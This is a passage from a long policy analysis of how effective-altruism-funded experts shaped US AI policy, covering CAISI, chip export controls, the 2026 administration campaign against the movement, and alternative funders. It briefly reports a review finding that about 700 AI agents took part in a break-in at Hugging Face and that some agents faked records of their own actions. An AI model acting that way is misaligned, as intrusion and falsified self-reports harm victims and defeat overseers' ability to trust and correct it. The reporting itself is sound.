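Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The reporting duty that RAND had helped with therefore had little time to work. The nearest replacement is the voluntary safety pact of September 2026, in which Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing". ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, notes that the administration has not said how it will monitor the companies.

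The institute narrowly outlasted the order that had given it much of its work. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that the administration targeted it in February 2025 for mass firings of probationary employees. Most of its staff were on probation because the institute was so new, according to Fortune (2025), and Kelly left that month. As of March, the institute had escaped the cuts. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) attributed this to pushback in Congress, general support from technology companies and the technical expertise of the staff.

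The last of those reasons is some of the best evidence that expertise can protect an institution from a hostile administration. But it doesn't show how much people with effective altruism ties contributed, and the companies' support may have mattered more.

The administration then renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made use of it. In May 2026 the center extended its testing agreements to Google, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated the agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic first signed in 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI also published assessments of Chinese models. For about a year, an institution begun under Biden seemed secure under Trump.

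CAISI's position has since deteriorated. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, as director and replaced him within days. A department official said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realizing he had worked for Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, a scientist who had served in the first Trump administration, resigned after three months. The department confirmed Fall's departure to Axios but gave no reason (*Scoop*, 2026).

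In July the White House also left CAISI off the list of participants in Gold Eagle, its new program for sharing information about cyber threats, as NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* noted. Officials then told the center to stop publishing its model reviews while the administration implemented a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* took this from the Wall Street Journal, which relied on unnamed sources, but by November the Associated Press also reported that the center had stopped publishing them.

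By then the center had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and still had no permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that this will politicize the center's findings, while others think it could bring the center more prominence and money. The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Representative Jay Obernolte wants Congress to make it permanent, and the draft bill he released with Lori Trahan in June would also have given it more money. Until such a law passes, any administration can rename, sideline or close the center.

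The chip controls have lasted best, though not intact. The Trump administration had lifted restrictions on Nvidia's H20, a less powerful chip for the Chinese market, and was considering the same for the company's Blackwell chips when MacKenzie made ARI's case for Banks's bill in *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision*. The Washington Examiner's April 2026 article says that the administration "rescinded the rule restricting chip exports", but that cannot mean the whole system, because in July 2026 *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, from Senator Jim Banks's office, still described Trump's restrictions on the most advanced chips as something to write into law. The rescinded rule was more likely the one that Biden issued in his last days in office, which would have limited chip sales to much of the world.

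Congress may yet make some of the controls harder to undo. *Tech* (2026), a news report posted on Banks's website, says that three bills were in the main package of amendments to the Senate's next defense bill. The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar the sale of highly advanced chips to China for 18 months, down from two years in an earlier version. The MATCH Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, and the Chip Security Act would make companies track their chips abroad. Many technology companies opposed all three. But in mid-July, Senate Democrats blocked debate on the defense bill over its cost and the Iran war. Even inclusion in a Senate package doesn't guarantee that a measure will become law, as the GAIN AI Act had shown the year before.

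What happened to the people depended on where they worked. Biden's White House advisers left with him, as political staff nearly always do when the other party wins, so their departure is not evidence that the source of their earlier funding mattered. Pirate Wires found that most of the senior ones went to universities and think tanks, and some to the AI industry. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog, counted 22 former staff from across the Biden administration at OpenAI alone, though many of them may never have worked on AI policy.

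Matheny still ran RAND in April 2026, but no public evidence suggests that he had the access to Trump's White House that he had to Biden's. Horizon fellows continued to work in Congress, including in Republican offices such as Banks's, and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank close to Trump's party, has also taken fellows. Because Horizon's fellows answer to whichever office hosts them, the program can adapt to an election more easily than an adviser who helped write one president's orders, but it is less able to ensure that any particular policy survives.

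### Influence is not benefit

Funded experts' influence on a policy counts in favor of the funding only if the policy was good. The chip controls are the most important of the four cases and the hardest to judge. Sheehan called them a bet whose success would affect the global balance of economic and technological power. By July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K3, an openly available model competitive with some of the world's leading systems. Critics can reasonably ask what nearly four years of controls achieved in return for lost American sales and worse relations with China.

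A defender of the chip controls would reply that Chinese companies might be further ahead without them. The Trump administration has been weighing sanctions on Chinese AI firms accused of distilling American models, which means training their own systems on those models' output. If the allegations are true, part of China's progress depended on copying, and Kimi K3 is weaker evidence that the controls failed. Nobody can observe how China would have done with free access to American chips, so this argument is unlikely to be settled soon.

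The controls are also somewhat at odds with Open Philanthropy's hope that CSET would make security officials less preoccupied with technological superiority. They were the most consequential policy that CSET's people helped write, and they were meant to preserve a large American lead. Someone who fears an uncontrolled race might still support them because a lead could give American companies time to be careful, but the controls don't require companies to use the time that way.

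The critics disagreed about the executive order. Cruz argued that it would discourage innovation and protect established companies. Raji shared his worry about established companies, but the order also addressed her priorities, bias and privacy, in sections that had little to do with RAND. She may have considered RAND's part the least valuable part of a useful order, while Cruz considered it among the worst parts. Trump's revocation of the order limited both the harm and the good that section 4 could do.

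The Washington Examiner also objects that officials with ties to Open Philanthropy's grantees supported policies that Anthropic wanted while Moskovitz owned part of Anthropic. In 2025 he moved the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. Buchanan says he followed all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. A proven conflict would be a good reason to examine the arguments for the controls more closely, but it would not show that the controls were a mistake.

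Banks's GAIN AI Act might have done little good if it had passed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control* reports Nvidia's argument that there was no evidence of American customers having trouble getting advanced chips on time. If Nvidia was right, the bill would have addressed a problem that barely existed, but a rule giving Americans priority in a shortage would also have cost Nvidia less when there was no shortage.

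The testing center, CAISI, has the broadest support. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money, and in 2025 the head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said that abolishing CAISI's predecessor would not make American companies more competitive. Supporters of very different policies can all use an accurate measurement of what a model can do. But CAISI revealed little about its methods even when it was publishing, and since it stopped, outsiders have had almost no way to judge whether its tests are any good.

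## Whether the label caused the losses blamed on it

Critics of effective altruism money, and many of its recipients' friends, say that the label reduced the recipients' influence in Washington. To show this, someone has to point to a specific loss, such as a grant, contract, job or meeting, and give a reason to think that whoever lost it would have kept it without the label. A hostile post on X is much weaker evidence, because officials often insult people and then keep working with them.

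The table lists the recorded cases by date. The last column grades the evidence that the label caused each loss, so a large loss can have a poor grade.

| Date | Event | Loss | Evidence that the label was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | House Science Committee leaders question NIST's plans to fund outside AI safety research | Possibly an award to RAND | Fair: their stated concern was transparency |
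| September 2024 | Senator Cruz demands an account of RAND's part in Biden's executive order | None known, beyond staff time | Good: he attacked the funder as well as the order |
| February 2025 | Staff at the AI Safety Institute expect mass firings | None by March | Poor: other offices faced the same cuts |
| Spring 2025 | The Center for AI Policy runs short of money after eight funders refuse it | Most of its staff and work | Poor: funders mostly gave other reasons |
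| First half of 2026 | The Pentagon blacklists Anthropic | Military business | Poor: the two sides disagreed about weapons and surveillance |
| April 2026 | Collin Burns loses the directorship of CAISI | A senior government post | Poor to fair: the reported reason was Anthropic |
| By May 2026 | Humans First separates from its effective altruist origins | A conservative partner | Fair: the two sides wanted similar policies |
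| June 2026 | Export controls lead Anthropic to take its best models offline | Nearly three weeks of business | Poor: the government lifted them on security grounds |
| Months before September 2026 | White House officials advise against a meeting between Dario Amodei and Trump | A meeting | Fair: one unnamed official called Amodei "weird" |
| September 2026 | Pentagon officials attack effective altruism by name, and a hostile memo circulates in the White House | No grant, contract or post on record | Good for the attack, but there is no recorded loss to explain |

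### The letter about RAND

On December 14, 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to Laurie Locascio, the director of NIST, which was then setting up the AI Safety Institute. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (2023), from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office, lists them as the chairman, Frank Lucas, the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, and leaders of two subcommittees, including Foushee and Jay Obernolte. The lawmakers worried about the transparency of research at outside organizations the institute might fund. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) reported that they asked how the institute would award and oversee the money.

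The press turned the letter into a story about effective altruism. Politico covered it as a warning about a grant to RAND, and DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) linked it to RAND's effective altruist ties and its work on Biden's executive order. A month earlier, OpenAI's board had briefly removed Sam Altman, and many commentators had blamed directors with effective altruist connections.

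There seems to be no published account of whether NIST gave RAND the award, reduced it or dropped the plan, so this is only a possible loss. If the lawmakers did stop the award, it would be the only known case in which a funded think tank lost government money partly because of its ties.

The signatories had questioned the AI Safety Institute's plans, but they had nothing against AI safety work in general. Ten weeks later, half of them requested another $10 million to establish the institute. Haley Stevens and Obernolte led the request, and Lofgren joined it (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024).

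This makes the letter more worrying for the funded groups than an attack from Sacks. Sacks would presumably oppose strict AI rules whoever paid for the research behind them. These lawmakers supported the work but were uneasy about how outsiders would do it. But even if effective altruism had never existed, members of Congress would have had good reason to ask a new office how it chose its grantees. An open competition with published criteria would probably have answered most of their questions.

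### Posts, contracts and partners

The AI Safety Institute's troubles in February 2025 are weak evidence of a purge of effective altruists, because the administration was cutting science and technology agencies generally. Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025) reports that employees of NIST's CHIPS offices, which handle semiconductor subsidies, were also bracing for firings. A purge of effective altruists would be unlikely to target those employees.

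Burns's removal from CAISI a year later was a definite loss. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* cites a report in The Hill that the White House pushed Burns out four days after he started because of his ties to Anthropic. The reported reasons do not include his time at OpenAI.

The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time, so a former employee of the company would have been an awkward choice even without the effective altruism label. The label may have contributed indirectly, because some officials disliked Anthropic partly for its effective altruist connections. But replacing Burns with Chris Fall, who had served in Trump's first administration, did not restore the center's standing.

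Anthropic lost much more than Burns did. ARY News' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* reports that the Pentagon blacklisted the company after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Effective altruism may have influenced Anthropic's refusal, but the Pentagon would have had the same quarrel with any supplier that refused those uses.

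It is less clear whether the label contributed to the June export controls. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking complained that Anthropic had failed to "appreciate the ideological differences" between them. The White House said it imposed the controls because Anthropic had made its Mythos model available to a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. NDTV reported that the government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had addressed the government's security concerns. Anthropic could not have changed its founders' history in that time, so the quick settlement suggests that security, or at least something open to negotiation, mattered more than the label.

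The clearest example of a lost meeting also involved Anthropic. Some of its staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and Trump, and White House officials advised against it. One senior official told Curi and Caputo that "Dario's a little too weird" for the president. The official may have meant the same reputation for weirdness that Berger accepts for Coefficient Giving, or may have meant Amodei's manner or politics. Curi and Caputo report that people around Trump think Anthropic employs too many Democrats, former Biden officials and "strange Californians".

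This story rests on one unnamed official, and the advice did not shut Amodei out of the White House. ARY News reports that he had a meeting there earlier in 2026, after which tensions seemed to ease. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) adds that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, and that Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, helped reopen communication with the company. Officials who needed to know about a dangerous model were willing to talk to its developers. At most, Amodei lost time with Trump himself because of the label. That could still matter a good deal, because Trump makes so many of the administration's decisions himself.

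The split with the pro-Trump group Humans First is a better test of the label because both sides wanted stricter control of advanced AI, so policy differences can't easily explain it. The group grew out of a project set up by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit known for warning about extinction. The early money was linked to Open Philanthropy. Amy Kremer of Humans First told the Washington Examiner that the arrangement "just wasn't going to work" because the left and the right operate differently and even use different words.

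Kremer was describing a divide between left and right, which is not quite the same as a divide over effective altruism. She might have found a progressive labor union just as hard to work with. Still, the Center for AI Safety lost a conservative partner. The cause of AI safety may have lost less than the center did, since Humans First kept asking for stricter rules under its own name.

### The September 2026 campaign

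The administration's attacks began as a response to warnings from inside the AI companies. On September 9, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, describe a surge of public attention that grew when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Amodei published his essay on September 12, and Altman and Elon Musk supported the idea. Trump rejected it on September 14, telling Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that "the whole thing is a hoax".

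Early that week the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Singer, who at first thought the post was satire, writes in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that the slogan appeared over a picture of Trump saluting, with a promise that the United States would continue to dominate AI.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, then told Fox News that effective altruism and the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Sacks repeated his argument about a "Doomer Industrial Complex". By September 17, Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, was describing an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. The picture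 with her article came from a post by @DoWCTO, the account of the department's chief technology officer, a title Michael also holds. The post and the Fox News interview therefore came from one office, which makes them weaker evidence of a government-wide policy than statements from two separate officials would have been.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's criticism of effective altruism is part of the same quarrel, but he may well have made it months earlier. Forlini quotes him accusing the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric" used to "strong arm the United States military into submission", but gives no date. The complaint fits the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over weapons and surveillance much better than it fits a debate about the pace of AI development.

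The memo began circulating in the White House in the week of September 21. Its author accused effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and hypothetical future people over living ones. Some effective altruists do argue that shrimp can suffer and that their suffering matters. The author also brought up abortion, veganism, civil rights for digital minds and Sam Bankman-Fried, but did not directly connect any of them to Amodei.

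Later reports have made the memo sound more official than it was. AFP's November article in Khaleej Times calls it "a White House memo", although its author works outside the White House. Curi and Caputo report that the author wrote it with Trump in mind, but they don't say whether Trump read it. A memo like this can influence what officials think of a grantee, but it doesn't commit any agency to withholding a grant. The memo Curi and Caputo describe is an attack on the movement's beliefs and connections, not a list of contracts to cancel.

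In October and November the attacks spread through the press, including student publications. The New York Post called effective altruism a "wacky cult", and the Daily Caller called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel". The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* attacked the Hugging Face investigators, and The Harvard Salient's *The Effective Altruism Trojan Horse at Harvard* claimed the movement gives its followers preferential access to jobs, including in government AI watchdogs. None of this coverage identifies a funded organization that lost a contract, a grant or a post because of the campaign.

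Two months is too short to be confident that no such loss will follow. Agencies often make funding decisions once a year, and an official who quietly passes over an applicant leaves no public record. The lack of recorded losses is good evidence that the administration did not carry out a visible purge that autumn, but much weaker evidence that officials treated applicants with and without the label alike.

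The campaign also does not seem to have reassured the public about AI. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and writes that worry about AI seems to have grown since the attacks began. A single poll result can't show growth, and Coxon's resignation and the agents' break-ins could explain any increase. The question also didn't measure opinion of effective altruism, and someone who fears AI can still think effective altruists are ridiculous for worrying about shrimp.

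The poll is therefore evidence against one supposed harm, that the label would turn ordinary Americans against the idea of catastrophic risk. It is weak evidence about influence in Washington, which depends on a few hundred officials and staff. Forlini reports a fear that the attacks could break up the emerging bipartisan agreement on AI rules. That would be much more serious than a week of criticism on social media, because Congress is unlikely to pass a major AI law with only one party's votes.

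### Separating the label from the policy

The September debate allows a rough comparison. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who aren't usually considered effective altruists, called for slower development, much as Amodei did. Trump turned down their request too, so the label can't be the main reason he refused a slowdown.

The objections that Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson stated would also apply equally to a proposal from a conservative senator with no effective altruist donors. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* reports that Trump thought the government already had enough criminal and regulatory authority over AI companies and that restrictions could help China. Johnson told CNN that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write the rules than the people building the technology, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot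 Wait for Disaster to Strike'*.

The timing is further evidence that AI policy was the motive. The Pentagon had shown little interest in effective altruists during the more than ten years they spent buying malaria nets and campaigning for farm animals, but it attacked them in the week their view of AI was suddenly getting attention. Singer believes that the movement's concern about AI, not its work on poverty or animals, angered the administration.

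But Trump's allies treated some people who wanted a slowdown more harshly than others. They made Amodei the face of AI "doomerism", while Altman escaped comparable treatment. Amodei had effective altruist connections, Democratic politics and a public fight with the Pentagon, and any of these might have been enough to make him a target. The comparison would be more useful with a Republican chief executive who had the same effective altruist connections, or a Democratic one who had the same Pentagon dispute and no such connections, but there is no obvious example of either.

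Forlini offers a way to reconcile these facts. She thinks opponents of regulation use culture-war attacks on effective altruism to discredit wider worries about AI before Congress can turn them into law. On this view, they attacked because they opposed the policy, and they used the label to do it. The label still does harm, but only to the extent that it does more damage than whatever they would have used instead.

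Anthropic's critics already called its staff Biden-era liberals, and one source close to the administration described Amodei's approach as "globalist". They could have used these insults even if Moskovitz had never given a dollar. But the effective altruism label gave the memo's author unusually good material, because it was associated with a convicted fraudster, a public forum full of odd ideas and a traceable list of donors. It is therefore fair to blame the label for part of the damage, though much less than the volume of abuse in September suggests.

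The strongest evidence that the label itself does harm comes from people who don't share the administration's politics. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), in the left-leaning New Republic, argues that rich technologists embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. A Democratic donor and technology entrepreneur told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and dangerous. This donor had invested in an AI company and was just as rude about AI safety, so the label may not have been the real objection. Gyauch-Lewis's complaint is harder to dismiss because it concerns the donors' wealth and power, and it would remain if Democrats won the next election.

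### What happened to the funded think tanks

No think tank suffered any of the largest recorded losses. Anthropic lost military business, several weeks of access to its own market and probably a meeting with the president, but it is a company with its own products and disputes. CSET and IAPS do not decide what the Pentagon may do with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. A critic who blames effective altruism grants for Anthropic's troubles has to show that officials also punished the grantees.

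RAND is the best place to look for such losses, because it depends heavily on the government and because politicians and reporters had been attacking its ties to effective altruism since 2023. According to Legis1, a site that follows lobbying, federal money made up $328 million of RAND's $514 million in receipts in the 2024 fiscal year. Losing even 1% of that federal money because of the label would have cost RAND about $3.3 million, more than the $2.5 million gift recorded in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025). Matheny could spend the gift as he chose, and he divided it among a technology policy training program, RAND's graduate school, a new center for China studies and a fund for research on emerging technology and security. RAND presumably accepted the risk because it thought it was unlikely to lose federal work or because unrestricted money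 is hard to find.

The Trump administration has continued to hire RAND. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, lists a January 2026 order worth up to $950,000 for nine months of work to inform decisions about space-based missile interceptors. The government gave RAND the work without a competing bidder, citing it as critical or essential research. In July the Pentagon was ready to pay one of RAND's research institutes almost $1 billion for work that included war-game simulations, according to RIA Novosti's *Пентагон готов заплатить RAND за моделирование военных игр* (2026). RIA Novosti is a Russian state agency and not an ideal source for Pentagon spending, but it was relaying an American announcement.

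RAND's *National Security Research Division* lists the Pentagon's office of the under secretary for research and engineering, which Emil Michael runs, among its recent sponsors. The list gives no dates or amounts, so it can't show that his office is paying RAND now. But it suggests that although Michael called effective altruism dystopian, his office has recently used one of the movement's best-known grantees.

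These contracts are better evidence about the earlier attacks than about the September campaign, because both dated examples came before it. The letter of 2023, Cruz's demands in 2024 and the Washington Examiner investigation of November 2025 did not stop the Pentagon from hiring RAND in 2026. RAND's long history with the military also protects it unusually well, and most of its defense research has nothing to do with extinction. IAPS has no comparable history and would be easier to drop. A fall in RAND's federal income would not prove much either, because the administration ended many research contracts in 2025 to save money.

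Congress provides some evidence about the smaller and newer groups. On September 15, ten House members, three of them Republicans, asked the leaders of both parties to act on AI oversight, security and transparency. They based much of their argument on METR and Redwood Research's review of the Hugging Face break-in. Redwood is a Coefficient Giving grantee. The reviewers found that about 700 AI agents took part in the attack and that agents had successfully faked records of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts examined.

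Two of the ten, Obernolte and Foushee, had signed the 2023 letter questioning NIST's plans to fund outside research. Less than three years later, they cited outside research by Redwood, a group that depends on effective altruist money, in the same week the Pentagon was attacking the movement. Obernolte, a Republican, was taking more of a political risk than Foushee, a Democrat with little to fear from Trump's allies. If the label had made Redwood's work unusable in Congress, he could have relied instead on what OpenAI had already admitted.

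FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026) also notes an investigation by Josh Hawley, a Republican senator with no known ties to effective altruism. Hawley and the House group had different histories and sources of advice, but neither had persuaded Trump to accept new rules. So the lawmakers who wanted to act were willing to use evidence from a group labeled as effective altruist, and Trump refused to act whether or not the request came from such a group.

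The least visible losses would be to individual careers. After the Washington Examiner investigated Horizon's fellows, a cautious chief of staff might have decided not to interview the next one, who would probably never learn why. Horizon is best placed to detect such losses because it knows how many offices its fellows approach and how many offers they receive. If it published those figures by year and party, outsiders could see whether Republican offices had begun to turn its fellows away.

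## Whether other funders would have stepped in

The expertise that Open Philanthropy paid for counts in its favor only if nobody else would have supplied it. Other possible funders can be roughly sorted by whether they were paying for work on frontier AI before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. After the release, any foundation, company or agency had an obvious reason to pay for AI advice. Open Philanthropy had made AI a priority in 2016, so a funder that was already supporting such work before the release is a more believable replacement.

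### Who was paying before ChatGPT

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, came closest. He chaired the National Security Commission on AI, and when it finished its final report, he used his own money to keep its team going, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The result was the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which focused on American competitiveness as AI and other technologies reshaped the world. Schmidt announced it on October 5, 2021 (SCSP, *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project*, 2021), 13 months before ChatGPT's release and less than three years after CSET's first grant.

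Schmidt could therefore have paid for part of what CSET did, probably including its work on chip export controls, since his commission also wanted the United States to stay ahead of China in chips. He seems less likely to have paid CSET to get security officials to think more about AI accidents.

Before 2022, the federal government was also paying for AI expertise through its research agencies and the commission. But the commission was temporary, and its team needed a private donor once it closed. Congress itself hired few experts. Siegel Family Endowment's *Building Dynamic and Diverse Tech Capacity in Congress* (2023) put the number of technologists on congressional staff at just under 30. Travis Moore, the founder of TechCongress, thought Congress needed about 60.

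Congress has taken over a donor's project at least once. According to TechCongress, it started a fellowship in 2020 to help Congress work online during the pandemic, and the House later created and paid for its own digital service. This gives some support to the idea that the government would eventually step in, but the House acted after a fellowship had tried out the idea, and running digital services is less contentious than advising lawmakers on AI.

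The large general foundations were interested in technology policy but gave much smaller sums. The Hewlett Foundation gave $250,000 over two years from October 2019 for TechCongress, whose fellows worked on subjects from election security to drones, including AI ethics (Hewlett Foundation's *New America*). The Knight Foundation gave $1 million to expand the program from six fellows to 16 by 2020 (Knight Foundation's *TechCongress to promote better technology policy making and leadership in Congress*). It gave another $2.25 million in 2022, when Moore was emphasizing cybersecurity and privacy (Knight Foundation's *TechCongress to place more technologists in Congress*). The three grants totaled $3.5 million, about 6% of the money that launched CSET.

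At least one very rich donor outside effective altruism took extreme AI risk seriously before Open Philanthropy made it a priority. Campos and Schiff note that Elon Musk gave $10 million in 2015 to the new Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce risks from advanced AI. But Musk also helped found OpenAI that year, so his concern about AI risk didn't necessarily lead him to fund Washington think tanks.

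Companies began funding fellowships later. By the end of 2023, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) had a "rapid response" group of six AI fellows in Congress. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the money, and foundations, nonprofits and individuals gave the rest, according to Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*. AAAS has continued to recruit AI fellows, and Vanderbilt School of Medicine's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025) advertised an AI group in the legislative branch for 2026–27.

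| Possible substitute | Before ChatGPT | Since ChatGPT | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt's network | SCSP (2021) and salaries for some White House science staff | Some AI safety research | National competitiveness |
| Hewlett Foundation | $250,000 for TechCongress (2019) | Still a broad interest in technology policy | Technical skill in Congress |
| Ford Foundation | Early money for TechCongress | $815,000 in two grants (2023), then Humanity AI (2026) | Technology and the public interest |
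| MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network | None identified | Partners in Humanity AI (2026) | AI's effects on society |
| TechCongress | A planned 16 fellows a year by 2020 | 16 fellows in 2026 and a separate AI Safety Fellowship | Technology policy of all kinds |
| AAAS | 30 congressional fellows in 2019 | A group of AI fellows, partly paid for by companies | Science, and now AI |
| Federal government | The National Security Commission on AI | The AI Safety Institute and its successors | Security, then model testing |
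| AI companies | Lobbying | Lobbying and part of the AAAS group | Rules that affect their business |

No other funder in the table was spending tens of millions of dollars on independent frontier AI policy work before November 2022. Schmidt had the money and was interested in closely related subjects. The others would have needed either a different view of which AI problems mattered or a much larger budget for working on them.

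### What the foundations chose later

If the general foundations had just been slow, they should have moved into frontier AI once it was widely discussed. Some of their grants did go in that direction. In November 2023, the Ford Foundation gave $200,000 to a working group on AI policy that covered both near-term and long-term harms. It gave TechCongress $615,000 the same month, according to the Ford Foundation's *Techcongress Foundation*.

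The better test is Humanity AI, a fund that Ford, MacArthur, Omidyar, Packard and six other foundations started together. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes its first awards, in 2026. Twelve organizations shared $8 million, and the fund set aside another $10 million for an open call. Ten of the awards were for $500,000 each:

- The AI Now Institute is to study accountability for AI's effects on labor, climate and government.
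- The Pulitzer Center is to help journalists report on AI.
- Student Defense is to write guidance for colleges that adopt AI, especially those with little money.
- TechEquity is to hold the technology industry accountable for its economic effects.

The largest award, $3 million, pays for a project led by the research group Data & Society to hold discussions in libraries about how AI should develop. Grants to the Council on Foreign Relations and the Partnership on AI have broad purposes and could support some work on frontier models, but none of the announced purposes mentions catastrophic risk or testing the most capable systems. Open Philanthropy's 2025 grant to IAPS was larger than the whole $8 million.

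These foundations had enough money to do what Open Philanthropy did. CSET's first grant would have been about a third of 1% of Ford's $16 billion endowment. But the foundations had other priorities. Raji and Venkatasubramanian would probably say those priorities were better, and would have liked the foundations to fund them sooner and on a larger scale.

But Humanity AI doesn't prove that the foundations would have ignored frontier AI if Open Philanthropy hadn't existed. By 2026 they knew that another donor was already spending heavily on catastrophic risk. A foundation that cared about both kinds of harm could reasonably have funded work on the one with less support.

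### Berger's claim about Redwood

After Redwood Research's work on the Hugging Face break-in, Smith asked Berger whether this kind of AI safety infrastructure would exist without philanthropic funding. Berger said it "clearly would not exist". He added that government AI safety institutes had found it hard to keep staff, and that regulators could later hire the experts philanthropy had supported.

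Redwood's grants make his claim plausible. Open Philanthropy gave the new institution $9.42 million in 2021, another $10.7 million in August 2022, before ChatGPT, and $5.3 million in its next grant. With the $36 million of November 2025, the four rounds total more than $61 million. It is hard to think of a company or agency that would have paid the first $20 million, because few people outside the field were asking for independent research on controlling AI systems that might deceive their developers.

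But Berger was answering a question about philanthropy in general, so his claim would still be true if Schmidt or Musk had paid instead. Redwood is also a technical research group. Washington had think tanks long before Open Philanthropy existed, and RAND and CNAS could have taken up AI with money from other funders. IAPS would be a closer parallel to Redwood because it is a new organization with a narrow subject and large grants from the same donor.

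Defenders of this funding have also argued the opposite when it suited them, saying that other funders would have stepped in. Campos and Schiff describe a long-running dispute over the $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in 2017. Critics inside the movement said the grant had sped up dangerous AI development. Defenders replied that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, so the grant made little difference to the pace of progress, and that it may have won Open Philanthropy some influence over safety.

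The two arguments are compatible because OpenAI had rich backers from the start, while a new institute for AI governance had nothing to sell them. But a defender can't assume that other donors would have made the grants that look bad in hindsight but not the ones that look good. Someone has to identify the other donor in each case.

### Whether one large donor kept others away

The opposing argument is that other donors were missing because Open Philanthropy was there. Economists use the term "crowding out" for cases where one funder's presence leads others to give less or nothing. A foundation officer who sees a field with a multibillion-dollar donor may decide that the next $500,000 will do more elsewhere. Potential donors may also dislike the dominant donor's ideas and not want to be associated with them.

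Coefficient Giving itself avoids fields for the first of these reasons. Berger told Smith that it spends money on keeping the United States flourishing but doesn't spend more, partly because that work is "not as neglected" as its other causes. A donor who reasons this way would have seen less need to fund AI policy once Open Philanthropy was funding it. Open Philanthropy therefore quite likely crowded out some donors who sympathize with effective altruism, since the movement teaches them to look for neglected causes.

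TechCongress's early history suggests that crowding out was less important among other donors. Moore first met with funders in January 2015 and expected money by March or April, but it did not come until November, even though an $8,000 crowdfunding campaign had led to a profile in the Washington Post. These funders were slow to pay for technical staff in Congress, and Open Philanthropy cannot have scared them away, because it had not yet made AI a priority. Knight, Ford and others later increased their support for TechCongress while Open Philanthropy was spending far more on related work, which also counts against crowding out. The Packard Foundation's *TechCongress Foundation* lists $450,000 in 2023 and again in 2026.

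The evidence from FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, is harder to interpret. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and CSET among the nonprofit's main supporters for 2025. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* records a single Open Philanthropy grant that September of $28.7 million over three years, which would be about 95% of the total if the total was only slightly above $30 million. CSET also got most of its own money from Open Philanthropy. The list is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that donors in this field join one another. The other donors may have given little because Open Philanthropy gave so much, or they may never have intended to give more.

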